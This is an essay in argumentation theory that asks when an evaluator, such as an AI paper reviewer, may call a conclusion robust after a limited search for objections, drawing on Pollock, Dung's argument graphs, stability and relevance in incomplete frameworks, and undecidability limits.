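# Whether a Bounded Search for Objections Justifies Calling a Conclusion Robust in AI Evaluation

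## What an evaluator claims when it calls a conclusion robust

Something is robust if it stays the same while something else changes. A bridge can be robust to wind, and a statistical result can be robust to the choice of model. A conclusion is usually called robust if it holds up under criticism, meaning that someone has looked for reasons to reject it and found none that succeed. Peer reviewers use the word for papers, auditors use it for safety arguments, and AI systems now use it when they check the work of researchers or other AI systems.

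An evaluator is a person or AI system that examines a conclusion and gives a verdict on it. An objection is an argument that would make the conclusion unacceptable if left unanswered, and a reply is an argument that defeats an objection. A bounded search for objections stops after limited time, computation or attempts, without having covered every possible objection. Almost all real searches are bounded, which raises the question of what an evaluator may say about a conclusion when the search ends and every objection found has a reply.

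Suppose a study finds that pupils who used a tutoring programme scored higher on a year-end mathematics test than pupils who did not use it, and the researchers conclude that the programme improves mathematics learning. An editor asks an AI reviewer whether the study supports this conclusion. The reviewer raises 12 objections, including that the sample was too small and that the test resembled the programme's own exercises. It finds a reply to each one in the paper's data and methods and reports that the conclusion is robust.

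The example is invented, but AI systems already review papers on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The system looked for errors in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, and then criticised its own draft for unsupported claims and missing details. It gave no score or recommendation, and so no verdict like the one in the example. In a survey, 46.6% of the responding committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, not error rates, but they suggest that a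 long list of objections can have serious gaps.

### Rebutting and undercutting objections

The philosopher John Pollock called objections "defeaters" and sorted them by what they attack. He first drew the distinction in 1970 and restated it in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). When a reason P supports a conclusion Q without guaranteeing it, a rebutting defeater is a reason to think Q is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P shows anything about Q. Pollock's example of undercutting is an object that looks red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, but you gain no reason for thinking it is another colour, since red things also look red in red light.

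In the tutoring example, a larger trial that found no improvement would be a rebutting objection. An undercutting objection would be that the pupils had volunteered for the programme, and pupils keen enough to volunteer tend to improve anyway. The programme may still work, but the difference in scores would no longer be much evidence that it does. An evaluator who looks only for signs that the conclusion is false will miss undercutting objections, which matter most when the question is whether a study supports its conclusion.

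Prakken and Horty explain in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that Pollock left attacks on premises out of his scheme because he wanted to know what one may infer from a consistent body of information. But a reviewer cannot take the information for granted, since someone may have copied the test scores wrongly. Later systems for modelling argument add attacks on premises to Pollock's two kinds of attack.

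### How an argument graph settles what to accept

The standard formal account of when an argument stands comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung set out to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His account ignores the content of the arguments and represents them as an argument graph, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which.

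An argument is acceptable relative to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable relative to S. Under grounded acceptance, Dung's most cautious standard, the accepted arguments form the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, one can build this set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until a round adds nothing. The first round adds the arguments that have no attackers, and each later round adds the arguments that the current set defends. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the same construction in methods for decision-making with large language models.

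Let c be the conclusion that the tutoring programme works, together with the reasons for it. Let o1 be an objection that attacks c, and r1 a reply that attacks o1. Only r1 has no attacker, so the first round gives {r1}. The second round adds c, because r1 attacks o1, the only attacker of c. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded set is {r1, c} and c is accepted.

If a second objection, o2, attacks c and has no reply, the first round gives {r1, o2}, since neither has an attacker. Nothing in that set attacks o2, so c cannot be added and the process stops. A new reply r2 that attacks o2 would bring c back. An argument can also exclude c indirectly. If o2 never appears but someone finds an argument o3 against the reply r1, then o3 enters the set first, and o1 follows because o3 attacks r1, the only attacker of o1. Since o1 attacks c, c is left out.

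The verdict on c was reversed in these cases although nothing already in the graph was wrong. When o2 was added, o1 was still a failed objection and r1 was still a good reply to it. For a fixed graph, the procedure never removes an argument it has accepted, because F can only grow as S grows. Acceptance is revisable because the graph itself can grow. Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war, and he gives one of them the last word on the condition that "the exchange stops here".

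The AI reviewer's full graph has 25 arguments: the conclusion, 12 objections and 12 replies. Under grounded acceptance, the conclusion and all the replies are accepted. If a thirteenth objection is added with no reply, the accepted arguments are the 12 replies and the new objection. The conclusion is no longer accepted, because one unanswered objection is enough to exclude it, however many other objections have been answered.

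That may look too harsh, since some criticisms are minor. Pollock came to hold that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference can still weaken the inference's conclusion, and Dung's graph cannot represent this. The harshness matters less if "objection" covers only arguments that would make the conclusion unacceptable if they went unanswered, which excludes criticisms such as a complaint about a chart's labelling.

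If a larger trial suggests that the programme does not work, this rebutting objection and the original finding attack each other. Dung illustrates the pattern with the stock example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. With no further arguments, the grounded set is empty. An unanswered rebutting objection of equal standing therefore leaves c undecided, whereas an unanswered undercutting objection defeats it. An evaluator cannot accept c in either case.

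### What an accepted status leaves open

He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, apply these rules to research papers. In their language, Lara, authors declare their claims, evidence and known objections, and a program uses grounded acceptance to determine which claims stand. One case study follows a paper on pruning, a way of making language models smaller, through submission, review and rebuttal. A claim comparing the pruned model with the full one on a benchmark starts as "justified". Two objections then defeat it, one to the test protocol and one based on a conflicting replication. The rebuttal answers both, and the claim is justified again. A second claim, about low memory use in training, loses its justified status in the review round and does not regain it because the author offers no reply. These changes result from adding arguments, while the rules of assessment stay the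 same. He and Liu wrote the reviews and the rebuttal themselves, so the case illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often real claims change status.

He and Liu say that a status describes the declared case for a claim and does not establish that the claim is true. Their survey of 60 claims from research records shows that this case can be thin. Forty-eight of the claims lacked a complete supporting argument, nine were justified and three were defeated. The records yielded only three valid attacks, one for each defeated claim, so the nine justified claims had met no recorded objection. He and Liu cannot tell whether the original investigators left objections out or the encoding lost them, but in either case "justified" was an easy status to get.

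### Three claims in one word

When the AI reviewer reports that the tutoring conclusion is robust, it could be making any of these claims:

1. The conclusion survived the objections considered.
2. The conclusion would survive every objection in a stated class.
3. The conclusion would survive any objection.

Claim 1 describes what happened. It can be false, because a reply that looked good may be bad, and the risk grows with the number of replies. If each of the 12 replies had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 54%. But claim 1 covers only the objections that were raised, so a thirteenth objection next month would not change whether the conclusion survived the first 12.

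Claim 2 also covers objections the reviewer never thought of, but only those within a specified class. The class might be every objection to the statistics that a competent statistician could find with access to the data. If there were a thirteenth objection of that kind and it had no reply, the claim would be false even if the reviewer had missed it.

Some classes of objections are small enough for an evaluator to check completely. For example, Lara's rule for controlled experiments requires an author to answer only three questions: whether the experimenters assigned subjects at random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds outside the conditions tested. Checking all three gives only limited assurance. In He and Liu's own worked example, the author answers every question, but the claim is still defeated by an undercutting objection based on an experiment in which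 the effect had vanished. The record of that experiment was already among the declared evidence, but it counted against the claim only once someone built an argument on it. An evaluator can therefore have the evidence for a decisive objection without having formulated the objection.

Claim 3 covers all objections, including those that rest on data nobody has collected or theories nobody has thought of. Pollock draws a similar distinction between justified conclusions, which depend on the reasoning done so far, and warranted conclusions, which depend on all the reasoning that could be done.

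Hardly anyone could ever assert claim 3, so holding an evaluator to such distinctions may seem pedantic. The philosopher Trudy Govier's *Arguing Forever?* (1997) addresses a closely related problem, how many objections an arguer has to answer. It distinguishes an exhaustive case, which answers every objection that anyone has raised before a given time, from a good case, which answers only the significant ones. An objection is significant if it would refute the position if correct, or if the audience takes it seriously. Govier ties both to a date. Someone might complete a case on November 30, 1997 and meet a new objection on December 1.

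By this standard, the AI reviewer may not even have an exhaustive case, because it answered only the objections it generated and a critic may already have published another. Govier partly welcomes the result that no case is ever final, because it fits the fallibility of most of what people argue about, but she worries that students may find this open-endedness exhausting. She does not claim to have a full answer to which objections are significant. Anyone who asserts claim 2 has to address that problem, because naming the class of objections means saying which ones matter.

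A short list of objections may also reflect the searcher's ability more than the conclusion's strength. Govier reports that the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people about questions such as the causes of unemployment. Half could not state an objection to their own view. One, asked what someone who disagreed might think, answered, "I don't know. I seem to have covered everything."

Claim 2 follows from claim 1 if the evaluator has considered every objection in the stated class. If the class contains other objections, the evaluator needs a further premise, either about those objections or about the search that failed to find them. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) formalizes the general test using incomplete argument graphs, in which some arguments may or may not be present.

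### Why repeating the verdict is not enough

Consistency might seem to supply that premise. Suppose the editor runs the AI reviewer many times, rewords the request, and gets "robust" every time. In AI evaluation, "robust" often means that a system gives correct answers across repeated tries and small changes to the question.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency of this kind with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each variant, are all correct. A model that gets one of its 24 answers in a family wrong has a single-try accuracy of 96% for that family but a strict score of one third. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score.

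A low score on such a test would be a reason to distrust the AI reviewer, but a high score would not show that the tutoring conclusion can withstand further objections. The test varies the question and checks the answer against a known key, whereas the editor has no key and wants to know about arguments missing from the graph. Repeated runs help if they turn up new objections by widening the search, but agreement among the verdicts adds little. Mistakes can be consistent too. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on their strict measure to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. An AI reviewer with such a blind spot could miss the thirteenth objection on every run, and so could a different model brought in to check it.

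## Checking a verdict against every objection that might be added

If an evaluator can list the arguments that might still arise, it can test its verdict against them in advance. Suppose the AI reviewer of the tutoring study has considered the objection that the sample was too small (o1) and found a good reply (r1). The paper does not report how the pupils were chosen, so the reviewer suspects a second objection (o2), that the pupils volunteered and were keener than the rest. A reply (r2) could be that both groups had been improving at the same rate in the year before the programme began, but the paper gives no earlier scores to check this. The reviewer could ask the researchers about both points, but it can work out beforehand which answers would change its verdict.

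### Four ways to fill in one graph

An incomplete argument graph separates the arguments that certainly belong to it from those that may or may not. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a doctoral thesis on decision support for the Dutch police, also allows uncertain attacks, for cases where an evaluator has two arguments but cannot tell whether one attacks the other.

A completion is one way of settling all this uncertainty. It contains every certain argument, some selection of the uncertain ones (possibly all or none), and the attacks between the arguments it contains. If some attacks are uncertain, the completion settles those too. The result is an ordinary argument graph, so the rules of grounded acceptance apply to it.

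In the tutoring example, c, o1 and r1 are certain, while o2 and r2 are uncertain. Both objections attack c, and each reply attacks its own objection. That gives four completions:

| Uncertain arguments present | Grounded set | Is c accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| None | r1, c | Yes |
| o2 only | r1, o2 | No |
| r2 only | r1, r2, c | Yes |
| o2 and r2 | r1, r2, c | Yes |

A conclusion is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. Here c is possibly but not necessarily accepted. The completions are not weighted by probability, so acceptance in three out of four does not mean a 75% chance that c is accepted. If the pupils almost certainly volunteered and nobody kept the earlier scores, the second row is by far the most likely.

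Now suppose the authors send the earlier scores, and the scores confirm the reply. Then r2 becomes certain, only the last two rows remain, and c is accepted in both. The reviewer can now accept c without knowing whether the pupils volunteered.

### When a verdict is stable

A verdict is stable if no permitted addition can change it. Mailly and Rossit trace the idea to 2019 work by Testerink, Odekerken and Bex on systems that build arguments from rules and facts. In such a system, a stable verdict stays the same whatever consistent facts are added later.

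To carry this over to argument graphs, Mailly and Rossit start from a "universe", a finite set of all the arguments that anyone could put forward and the attacks between them. The present graph contains some of these arguments. A future graph contains all the arguments in the present graph and perhaps more. The verdict on c is stable if c is accepted in every future graph or in none.

This definition reduces to the two kinds of acceptance above. If we treat the arguments in the present graph as certain and the rest of the universe as uncertain, each completion keeps all the present arguments and adds some selection of the others. The completions are therefore the same as the future graphs, and the verdict on c is stable if and only if c is necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted.

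The second possibility means that a stable verdict can go against a conclusion. If the pupils did volunteer and the universe contains no reply, c fails in every completion, so its rejection is stable. Knowing this can be useful, as in Mailly and Rossit's example of a negotiator who works out that the argument for her favourite offer will fail however the debate goes, and who does better to argue for her second choice instead. An evaluator that reports a stable verdict therefore has to state which verdict it is.

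When c is necessarily accepted, the evaluator can claim that c stands whichever objections on its list are added. It can do so without waiting for anyone to raise them, and even if it doesn't know which of them are sound.

### Which argument to examine next

If the verdict is not stable, usually only some of the missing information could still change it. An uncertain argument is relevant if settling whether it belongs to the graph can be a necessary step towards a stable verdict. Odekerken's formal definition is based on partly filled-in graphs in which the verdict is stable but would no longer be if any settled point were reopened. Whatever had to be added or removed to reach such a graph is relevant.

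Odekerken, in *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, uses an easier test to build the first algorithms for listing relevant arguments. Adding an argument is relevant to the acceptance of c if, in some completion, c is not accepted but would be if that argument were added. In the tutoring example, adding r2 is relevant because it makes c accepted in the completion that contains o2 alone. Ruling out o2 is relevant for the same reason. A second reply to o1 would be irrelevant, since r1 already defeats o1 and nothing on the list attacks r1.

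An evaluator can stop checking once nothing relevant is left. Xiong and Zhang (2025) prove in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* that a verdict on a set of arguments is stable exactly when no uncertain element is relevant to it. For a single conclusion c in a graph where only arguments are uncertain, an unstable verdict means that two completions disagree about c. The first can be changed into the second by adding or removing one uncertain argument at a time. Every graph along the way is a completion, and the verdict must flip at some step, so the argument changed at that step is relevant. Conversely, adding or removing a relevant argument flips the verdict in some completion, so the verdict is unstable.

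An argument can be relevant without being urgent. The reviewer can make c safe by either confirming r2 or ruling out o2, so neither step is necessary. Xiong and Zhang call a step strongly relevant if every route to a stable verdict includes it. In the example, no step is strongly relevant to acceptance, but two are strongly relevant to rejection, because a stable rejection requires the reviewer both to confirm o2 and to rule out r2. A critic of the study therefore has more to establish than a defender.

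Xiong and Zhang ask these questions about a set of arguments, such as a conclusion together with all the replies that protect it, and whether the whole set is an acceptable position. This can be much easier to settle, because checking whether a given set defends itself involves only the attacks within it, the attacks on it and its attacks on those attackers. For three of the five standards of acceptance they study, they find polynomial-time methods for detecting relevance, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. They did not find such a method for grounded acceptance.

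### How much checking it takes

With n uncertain arguments there are up to 2^n completions, because each can be present or absent. Ten uncertain arguments give 1,024 completions, 20 more than a million, and 30 more than a billion. Uncertain attacks add to the number.

An evaluator does not always have to check every completion. Suppose the AI reviewer treats all 12 of its objections and all 12 replies as uncertain. That makes 16,777,216 completions, but if each reply attacks one objection and nothing attacks the replies, the reviewer only has to go through the list of objections once. The acceptance of c is stable if every objection has a reply that is certain to be available. The problem is harder when one argument has several roles, for instance when it defeats one objection and also defeats the reply to another, because the branches of the graph can then no longer be settled separately.

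For grounded acceptance, deciding whether a conclusion is necessarily accepted is coNP-complete. Anyone can easily confirm that a verdict is unstable once they have a completion that changes it, but no known method can always quickly find such a completion or rule one out. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Deciding whether an argument is relevant is NP-complete, which makes it similarly hard.

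Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, study the same problems for arguments that have internal structure. ASPIC+ is a formal system that builds arguments from facts and from rules of the form "if these things hold, then usually this follows". Here it is uncertain which facts will be added. Stability is again coNP-complete, but relevance moves to a harder class because it requires one search inside another. The program has to search for a set of facts that settles the verdict and, for each candidate set, check that no further facts would unsettle the verdict.

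An older approximation avoids the heaviest computation. Every verdict it labels stable is stable, but it misses some stable verdicts. It mislabelled 69 of 1,689 statements, or about 4%, on test cases built from a Dutch police system, and 109 of 714,431 on artificial cases. If an evaluator must accept some errors, these are preferable, because missing a stable verdict leads to an unnecessary question, whereas wrongly labelling a verdict stable would end the inquiry too early.

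The exact method of Odekerken and colleagues makes no such errors. It encodes the problem as logical rules and uses a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample, a consistent set of further facts that would change the verdict. If the solver proves that none exists, the verdict is stable. On the police cases, both methods took about 0.1 seconds. On the largest artificial cases, with 5,000 literals (statements or their negations), the exact method averaged 1 second and the approximation averaged 82 seconds.

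Checking whether a fact is relevant took longer. To test a fact q, the program proposes a set of facts that includes q and checks that the set settles the verdict while the same set without q does not. Each failed proposal rules out many others. If a proposed set leaves the verdict open, the solver returns a larger set under which the verdict still differs, and the program drops every subset of that larger set. If the verdict is settled even without q, the program drops every set that contains the proposed one. On the police cases this took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 at most. On artificial cases with 100 literals, the program finished 46 of 75 within the limits of ten minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory, but only 13 with 150 literals. Both problems became slower when some rules took priority over others. These figures suggest that computation is not a major obstacle for an evaluator with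 a few dozen well-organised facts, though it could become one in a large, poorly organised dispute.

### Arguments that come and go together

A plain argument graph treats uncertain arguments as independent, which can make a conclusion look more fragile than it is. In an example from Odekerken and colleagues, a web shop presents itself as long established and has a page on a review site, but it has few reviews. This is suspicious because a shop with such a page should have many reviews unless it is new. The investigator does not yet know when the shop was registered.

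If the shop turns out to be new, the missing reviews are not evidence against it. But then the shop has lied about its age, which is itself suspicious. The conclusion that the shop is suspect is therefore stable, although the argument from the missing reviews is not. The plain graph has a completion in which the recent registration defeats that argument while the argument from the lie is absent. This could never happen, because the registration date introduces both arguments at once, but the graph cannot represent that connection.

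Odekerken and colleagues prove that if an argument is accepted in every completion of the graph built from a set of rules and possible facts, its conclusion also holds whatever further facts come in. An evaluator that works with a plain graph may therefore miss some stable conclusions, but it will not wrongly call a conclusion stable with respect to the facts and rules on its list. The example is a reason to test the conclusion itself as well as each argument for it.

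### Fraud complaints to the Dutch police

The Dutch police have used stability since September 2019. They receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, and many leave out essential facts. Odekerken's thesis describes a system on the police website that asks for the missing facts and then advises people whether to file a complaint. By the time of the thesis, people had used it more than 300,000 times.

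The system first extracts facts from the person's account, and the person can correct them. It then applies 43 rules based on the criminal code and on the advice of police and prosecutors. If the verdict is stable, it stops and gives its advice. Otherwise it works out which facts are still relevant, asks about the one with the highest preset priority, and checks again. In one of Odekerken's illustrations, Ann has waited three months for a product but has not said whether she paid. If she did, the verdict is still open and the system keeps asking questions. If not, she is not a victim of fraud, whatever else she says, so there is no reason to question her further.

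The system can ask about 15 facts, each of which can be affirmed, denied or left open. That would give 14,348,907 combinations, but some answers exclude others, which leaves 5,443,200. The approximate stability check takes 1.7 milliseconds on average, so people do not notice the delay.

Analysts usually decide without regard to the system's advice, and they agree with it in about 85% of submitted complaints. That figure does not measure whether the system is right about stability. It is also weak evidence about people whom the system advised against complaining, because those who took the advice submitted nothing. Analysts sometimes disagree with the system because they decide later and may know more. For example, the police may have since investigated the web shop and found it to be fraudulent. The system's verdict was stable with respect to the 15 facts it could ask about, but the police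 finding was not one of them.

### Replies that depend on the line of attack

Under grounded acceptance, an accepted conclusion belongs to a single consistent set of arguments that answers every objection at once. This can seem too strict when the objections contradict each other. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, under which the defender may give different replies to different opponents.

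They illustrate it with a detective story. Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard claims he saw her leaving the library by the west exit at the time, and Mr Green claims he saw her leaving by the east exit. Mrs White testifies that Mustard spent the whole evening in the lounge with her and Professor Plum. Plum testifies that Green spent the whole evening in the study with him and Mrs White.

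The two sightings contradict each other, and so do the two replies. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty and Miss Scarlett's claim is not accepted. But an opponent who must be consistent can rely on only one sighting, and Miss Scarlett has an answer to each, so her claim is tenable by the standard of Andrews and colleagues.

They define three versions. Static tenability covers a single exchange and requires that the defender can answer any consistent set of objections by extending her position consistently. The other two are games in which both sides take turns and cannot withdraw what they have said. In strong tenability, only the defender has to answer attacks on her earlier moves, while in plain tenability the opponent also has to answer attacks on his. The defender succeeds if she always has a legal move when she needs one.

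The versions can give different verdicts. In one of their graphs, the defender has two possible replies to the opening objection, so her claim is statically tenable. But either reply commits her to something that leaves her no consistent answer to a later objection, so the claim is not strongly tenable. In another graph, the opponent wins the plain game only by raising two objections together, and loses if each side may add just one argument per turn. An evaluator that tests objections one by one can therefore overlook a combination that would succeed. The checks are also computationally hard. Static tenability is harder to decide than grounded stability unless some widely believed conjectures are false, and deciding who wins either of the two games is PSPACE-complete, as is typical for problems about who can force a win.

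Andrews and colleagues say they want to model how plausible a claim is, not whether it can be proved, and Miss Scarlett's case shows the difference. If Mrs White is telling the truth, Plum is not, and Green's sighting is left unanswered. If Plum is telling the truth, Mustard's is. Whatever happened that evening, at least one sighting has no answer. Having a separate reply to each sighting may be enough for a defendant, who only has to meet the case the prosecution brings, but an evaluator asked whether a study supports its conclusion needs replies that can all be true together. An AI reviewer that answers 12 objections one at a time could easily contradict itself, so it should check its replies against each other before it counts the objections as answered.

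### One argument missing from the list

All of these methods cover only arguments that someone has already listed. Let S be the evaluator's full list of arguments, certain and uncertain, and suppose c is accepted in every completion. Let x be an unattacked argument outside S that attacks c.

Nothing attacks x, so adding it to any completion of S keeps c out of the grounded set, just as o2 does when r2 is absent. A conclusion that was accepted in every completion is therefore accepted in none of them once x is added.

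Even if an evaluator with 20 uncertain arguments checked all 1,048,576 completions and found c accepted in each, adding x would reverse every verdict. Tenability does not protect c either, because an opponent can open with x and the defender will have no reply.

Something similar happened to the police system. Its developers extended the rules to cover attempted fraud, where the buyer realises in time that the seller will not deliver and so does not pay. Before that, the answer "I did not pay" could settle whether the police should take a complaint like Ann's. Under the extended rules, it no longer does. The earlier check was correct for the earlier rules, but it could not have anticipated a change in them. Odekerken also reports that the rules for fraud were fairly straightforward to write, while the rules behind possible counterarguments were harder, because experts without training in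 logic cannot easily foresee what an attack will do. People may therefore have the most trouble getting right the part of the list that matters most for stability.

Mailly and Rossit acknowledge that assuming a completely known universe of arguments is too strong in some contexts, and they suggest allowing uncertain attacks as well as uncertain arguments. This helps an evaluator who does not know which of the listed arguments attack each other, but it does not add arguments that nobody has listed.

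The evaluator needs a further premise to extend a stable verdict from S to the full set of arguments. It is enough to assume that no omitted argument has a chain of attacks leading to c. An argument has such a chain if it attacks c, or attacks something that attacks c, and so on for any number of steps.

The proof follows the rounds in which the grounded set is built. Let P contain c and every argument with a chain of attacks leading to c. Anything that attacks a member of P also has such a chain, so it belongs to P. A member of P enters the grounded set in a given round if the arguments accepted so far attack all of its attackers. Those attackers are in P, and so are any arguments that attack them. The same members of P therefore enter in each round whether or not the graph contains anything outside P. If all the omitted arguments are outside P, adding them cannot change the verdict on c.

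This premise is often stronger than necessary, because it excludes even bad objections that the evaluator could have answered at once. Suppose the researchers had assigned pupils to the tutoring programme at random. That would answer the objection that keener pupils chose the programme, and the same objection about richer pupils, pupils with more ambitious parents, or pupils with any other trait the reviewer never thought of. A general reply can therefore defeat a whole class of omitted objections without anyone listing them. But the reply must itself withstand omitted arguments, such as evidence that teachers moved some pupils between the groups after the draw. The reviewer would then have to rule out unknown problems with the random assignment, which is a much narrower task than ruling out every unknown difference between the pupils.

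## Whether every possible objection can be listed

An evaluator can extend a stable verdict beyond the listed arguments by making the closure assumption, which is that every objection that could matter is already on the list. For the AI reviewer of the tutoring study, this would mean that no critic will ever find a thirteenth objection that changes the verdict. There are logical limits to how far a longer search could justify this assumption.

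### Justified and warranted conclusions

New data can always bring a new objection. Even a reviewer who sets new data aside has a lot to cover, because the evidence it already holds may support objections that nobody has worked out. Suppose the tutoring paper has an appendix with the average scores in each of two schools:

| School | Programme pupils | Their average | Other pupils | Their average |
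|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| South | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

Across both schools, the programme pupils average 66 and the others 54, and the paper reports this gap of 12 points. Within each school there is no gap. Most of the programme pupils went to North, where both groups score higher. The objection that the school explains the gap undercuts the study's conclusion and needs no new data. The reviewer had the table when it called the conclusion robust, but it had not considered each school separately.

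The tutoring conclusion was justified in Pollock's sense until someone compared the schools, because no reasoning done up to then had defeated it. If the objection has no reply, the conclusion was never warranted, because further reasoning from the same information was enough to defeat it. In *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008), Pollock calls reasoning "synchronically defeasible" when new information can overturn its conclusions and "diachronically defeasible" when further thought alone can, and human reasoning is both.

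Warrant is still weaker than the claim that a conclusion would survive any objection, since new data can overturn even a warranted conclusion. It would be a good standard for a reviewer who has to judge a paper on the available evidence, but no general procedure can meet it.

### Why no procedure finds all and only the warranted conclusions

Pollock credits the argument to Raymond Reiter and David Israel, who each published it in 1980. It concerns first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "not", "and", "every" and "some". A theorem is a formula provable from the rules of logic alone. A machine can list the theorems, and nothing else, by working through every possible proof, starting with the shortest, so that each theorem appears eventually. Logicians call a set with such a procedure recursively enumerable. A result of Alonzo Church implies that no such procedure exists for the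 formulas that are not theorems.

Suppose a reasoner has a good but inconclusive reason to believe P. If not-P is a theorem, logic alone defeats P, so P can be warranted only if not-P is not a theorem. A cautious reasoner that wants to confirm this before accepting P can list theorems and watch for not-P. If not-P is a theorem, it will eventually appear, but if it isn't, the reasoner may wait forever, because not-P could always be further down the list.

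No method avoids the problem in general. A procedure that listed exactly the warranted conclusions could be given one inconclusive reason for P and no other information, so that only a proof of not-P could defeat P. It would then accept P if and only if not-P was not a theorem. Running it on every formula in turn, a little at a time, would list all the non-theorems, which Church's result rules out.

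If a reasoner waits until it is sure that nothing defeats a conclusion, it will therefore never accept some warranted conclusions. A reasoner that doesn't wait will sometimes accept conclusions that are justified at the time but not warranted.

A machine can list every objection that takes the form of a proof, because it can generate every proof. But it cannot in general establish that a given conclusion has no objection anywhere on the endless list. It also cannot calculate a stopping point for the search that is safe for every conclusion. Suppose a computable rule gave, for any P, a maximum length for the shortest proof of not-P, if there was one. A machine could then check every proof up to that length and settle whether not-P was a theorem. Church showed that no machine can settle this for all formulas.

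This limit applies to general procedures, so an evaluator can still settle many individual cases. The evaluator can also restrict the language. In propositional logic, which lacks "every" and "some", a machine can decide whether any formula is a theorem by checking a finite table. Pollock complains that nearly all automated systems for defeasible reasoning confine themselves to weak languages of this kind. The stability checks for argument graphs are certain for a similar reason, because they start from a finite list. But the tutoring study's critics do not write in a restricted language. Their objections draw on statistics, teaching and how schools work, and no procedure could generate them all, even in principle. The proof deals with the kind of objection that is easiest to recognise, one that a machine can check and that has no reply.

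### Acting on what is justified now

One could take this as a reason to ignore unlisted objections, since it seems unfair to demand that an evaluator rule them all out if nobody can. Pollock takes roughly this view. People reason in order to decide what to do, and they cannot wait for their reasoning to finish because it has no end. They act on what is justified at present and expect to retract some of it later. OSCAR, Pollock's reasoning program, works the same way. It will sometimes act differently than it would have with more time to think, but Pollock does not count that as irrational.

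In *Epistemology*, Pollock argues that real people cannot believe all the consequences of their beliefs, "so that is not something we should do". He is objecting to the many philosophers who study ideal agents that do believe all those consequences, and who treat real people as poor approximations of them. By the same reasoning, the AI reviewer has no duty to consider every possible objection. The support a conclusion needs may also vary, since according to *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* the threshold for counting as justified depends on context and is not fixed by logic alone. A teacher who wants to try the programme for a week presumably needs less support than a government that wants to buy it for every school.

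The computer scientist Ronald Loui gives limited searches a larger role. In *Process and Policy* (1992), he argues that formal disputes are an appropriate way to reason when a reasoner with limited resources has to search for arguments one after another. He says mathematical logic has encouraged several misconceptions, including the idea that disputation is not essential to reasoning. Prakken, in *Formalizing the procedural layer*, groups Loui with Nicholas Rescher and Thomas Gordon, who hold that a decision is rational if a fair and effective procedure produced it. On this view, the limits on reasoning belong in the rules of debate, and the designers of older logics were wrong to try to build them into the rules of inference.

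A court does not hear every possible argument, but its verdict can be legitimate if both sides had a proper chance to argue. *Game Mechanisms & Procedural Fairness* (Looks and Loui, 2003) mentions litigation and prosecution as contests that can be fair even though the two sides have different formal rules, because the difference suits the contest's purpose. It also says that the quality of an argumentation system's inferences comes from the quality of its procedure. If so, a bounded search for objections can justify a conclusion by itself, provided it was a good search.

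A reasoner that stops early might still end up with beliefs that contradict each other. The usual systems for building arguments in classical logic avoid this by assuming that a reasoner can construct every argument its premises support, which no real reasoner can do. In 2025, van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, worked with a system that drops the assumption. It asks for three much smaller abilities:

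- The reasoner can put forward each of its premises as an argument.
- If it has built one argument for a claim and another for the claim's denial, it can combine their premises and conclude that they are contradictory.
- If an argument contains premises on an unrelated subject, it can either do without them or show that they contradict each other.

These abilities, together with some conditions on how the reasoner ranks its arguments, keep the accepted conclusions consistent with each other. Suppose the AI reviewer answers an objection about differences between schools by saying that every school in the study ran the programme, and an objection about favouritism by saying that some teachers in the study did not know about the programme. It also assumes that teachers know which programmes their own school runs. From this assumption and its first answer, it can work out that all the teachers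 knew, which contradicts its second answer.

In van Berkel and colleagues' system, an opponent may suppose all three statements for the sake of argument and derive the contradiction, much as Socrates did with the people he questioned. The opponent is not committed to any of the three, so the reviewer has nothing in this argument to attack. As a result, no acceptable position can include all three.

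This only works if the reviewer has inferred what the teachers knew. If the reviewer never does, the system may let all three statements stand, because it measures consistency by what the reasoner can derive. In one of the paper's examples, a reasoner cannot draw every conclusion that classical logic allows from "penguins don't fly" and "birds fly", and the system assesses it by the conclusions it can reach. This is an achievement, since it shows that a limited reasoner need not be incoherent. But it doesn't rule out contradictions the reasoner hasn't found, let alone objections from outside its premises.

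Together, these arguments make a good case for accepting the tutoring conclusion once the reviewer has answered all 12 objections found in a decent search. They do not show that the conclusion is robust in the sense of withstanding objections the reviewer never considered, which needs a separate reason.

Pollock could answer that this reason need not be conclusive either, and I think that is the best reply a defender of the word "robust" can give.

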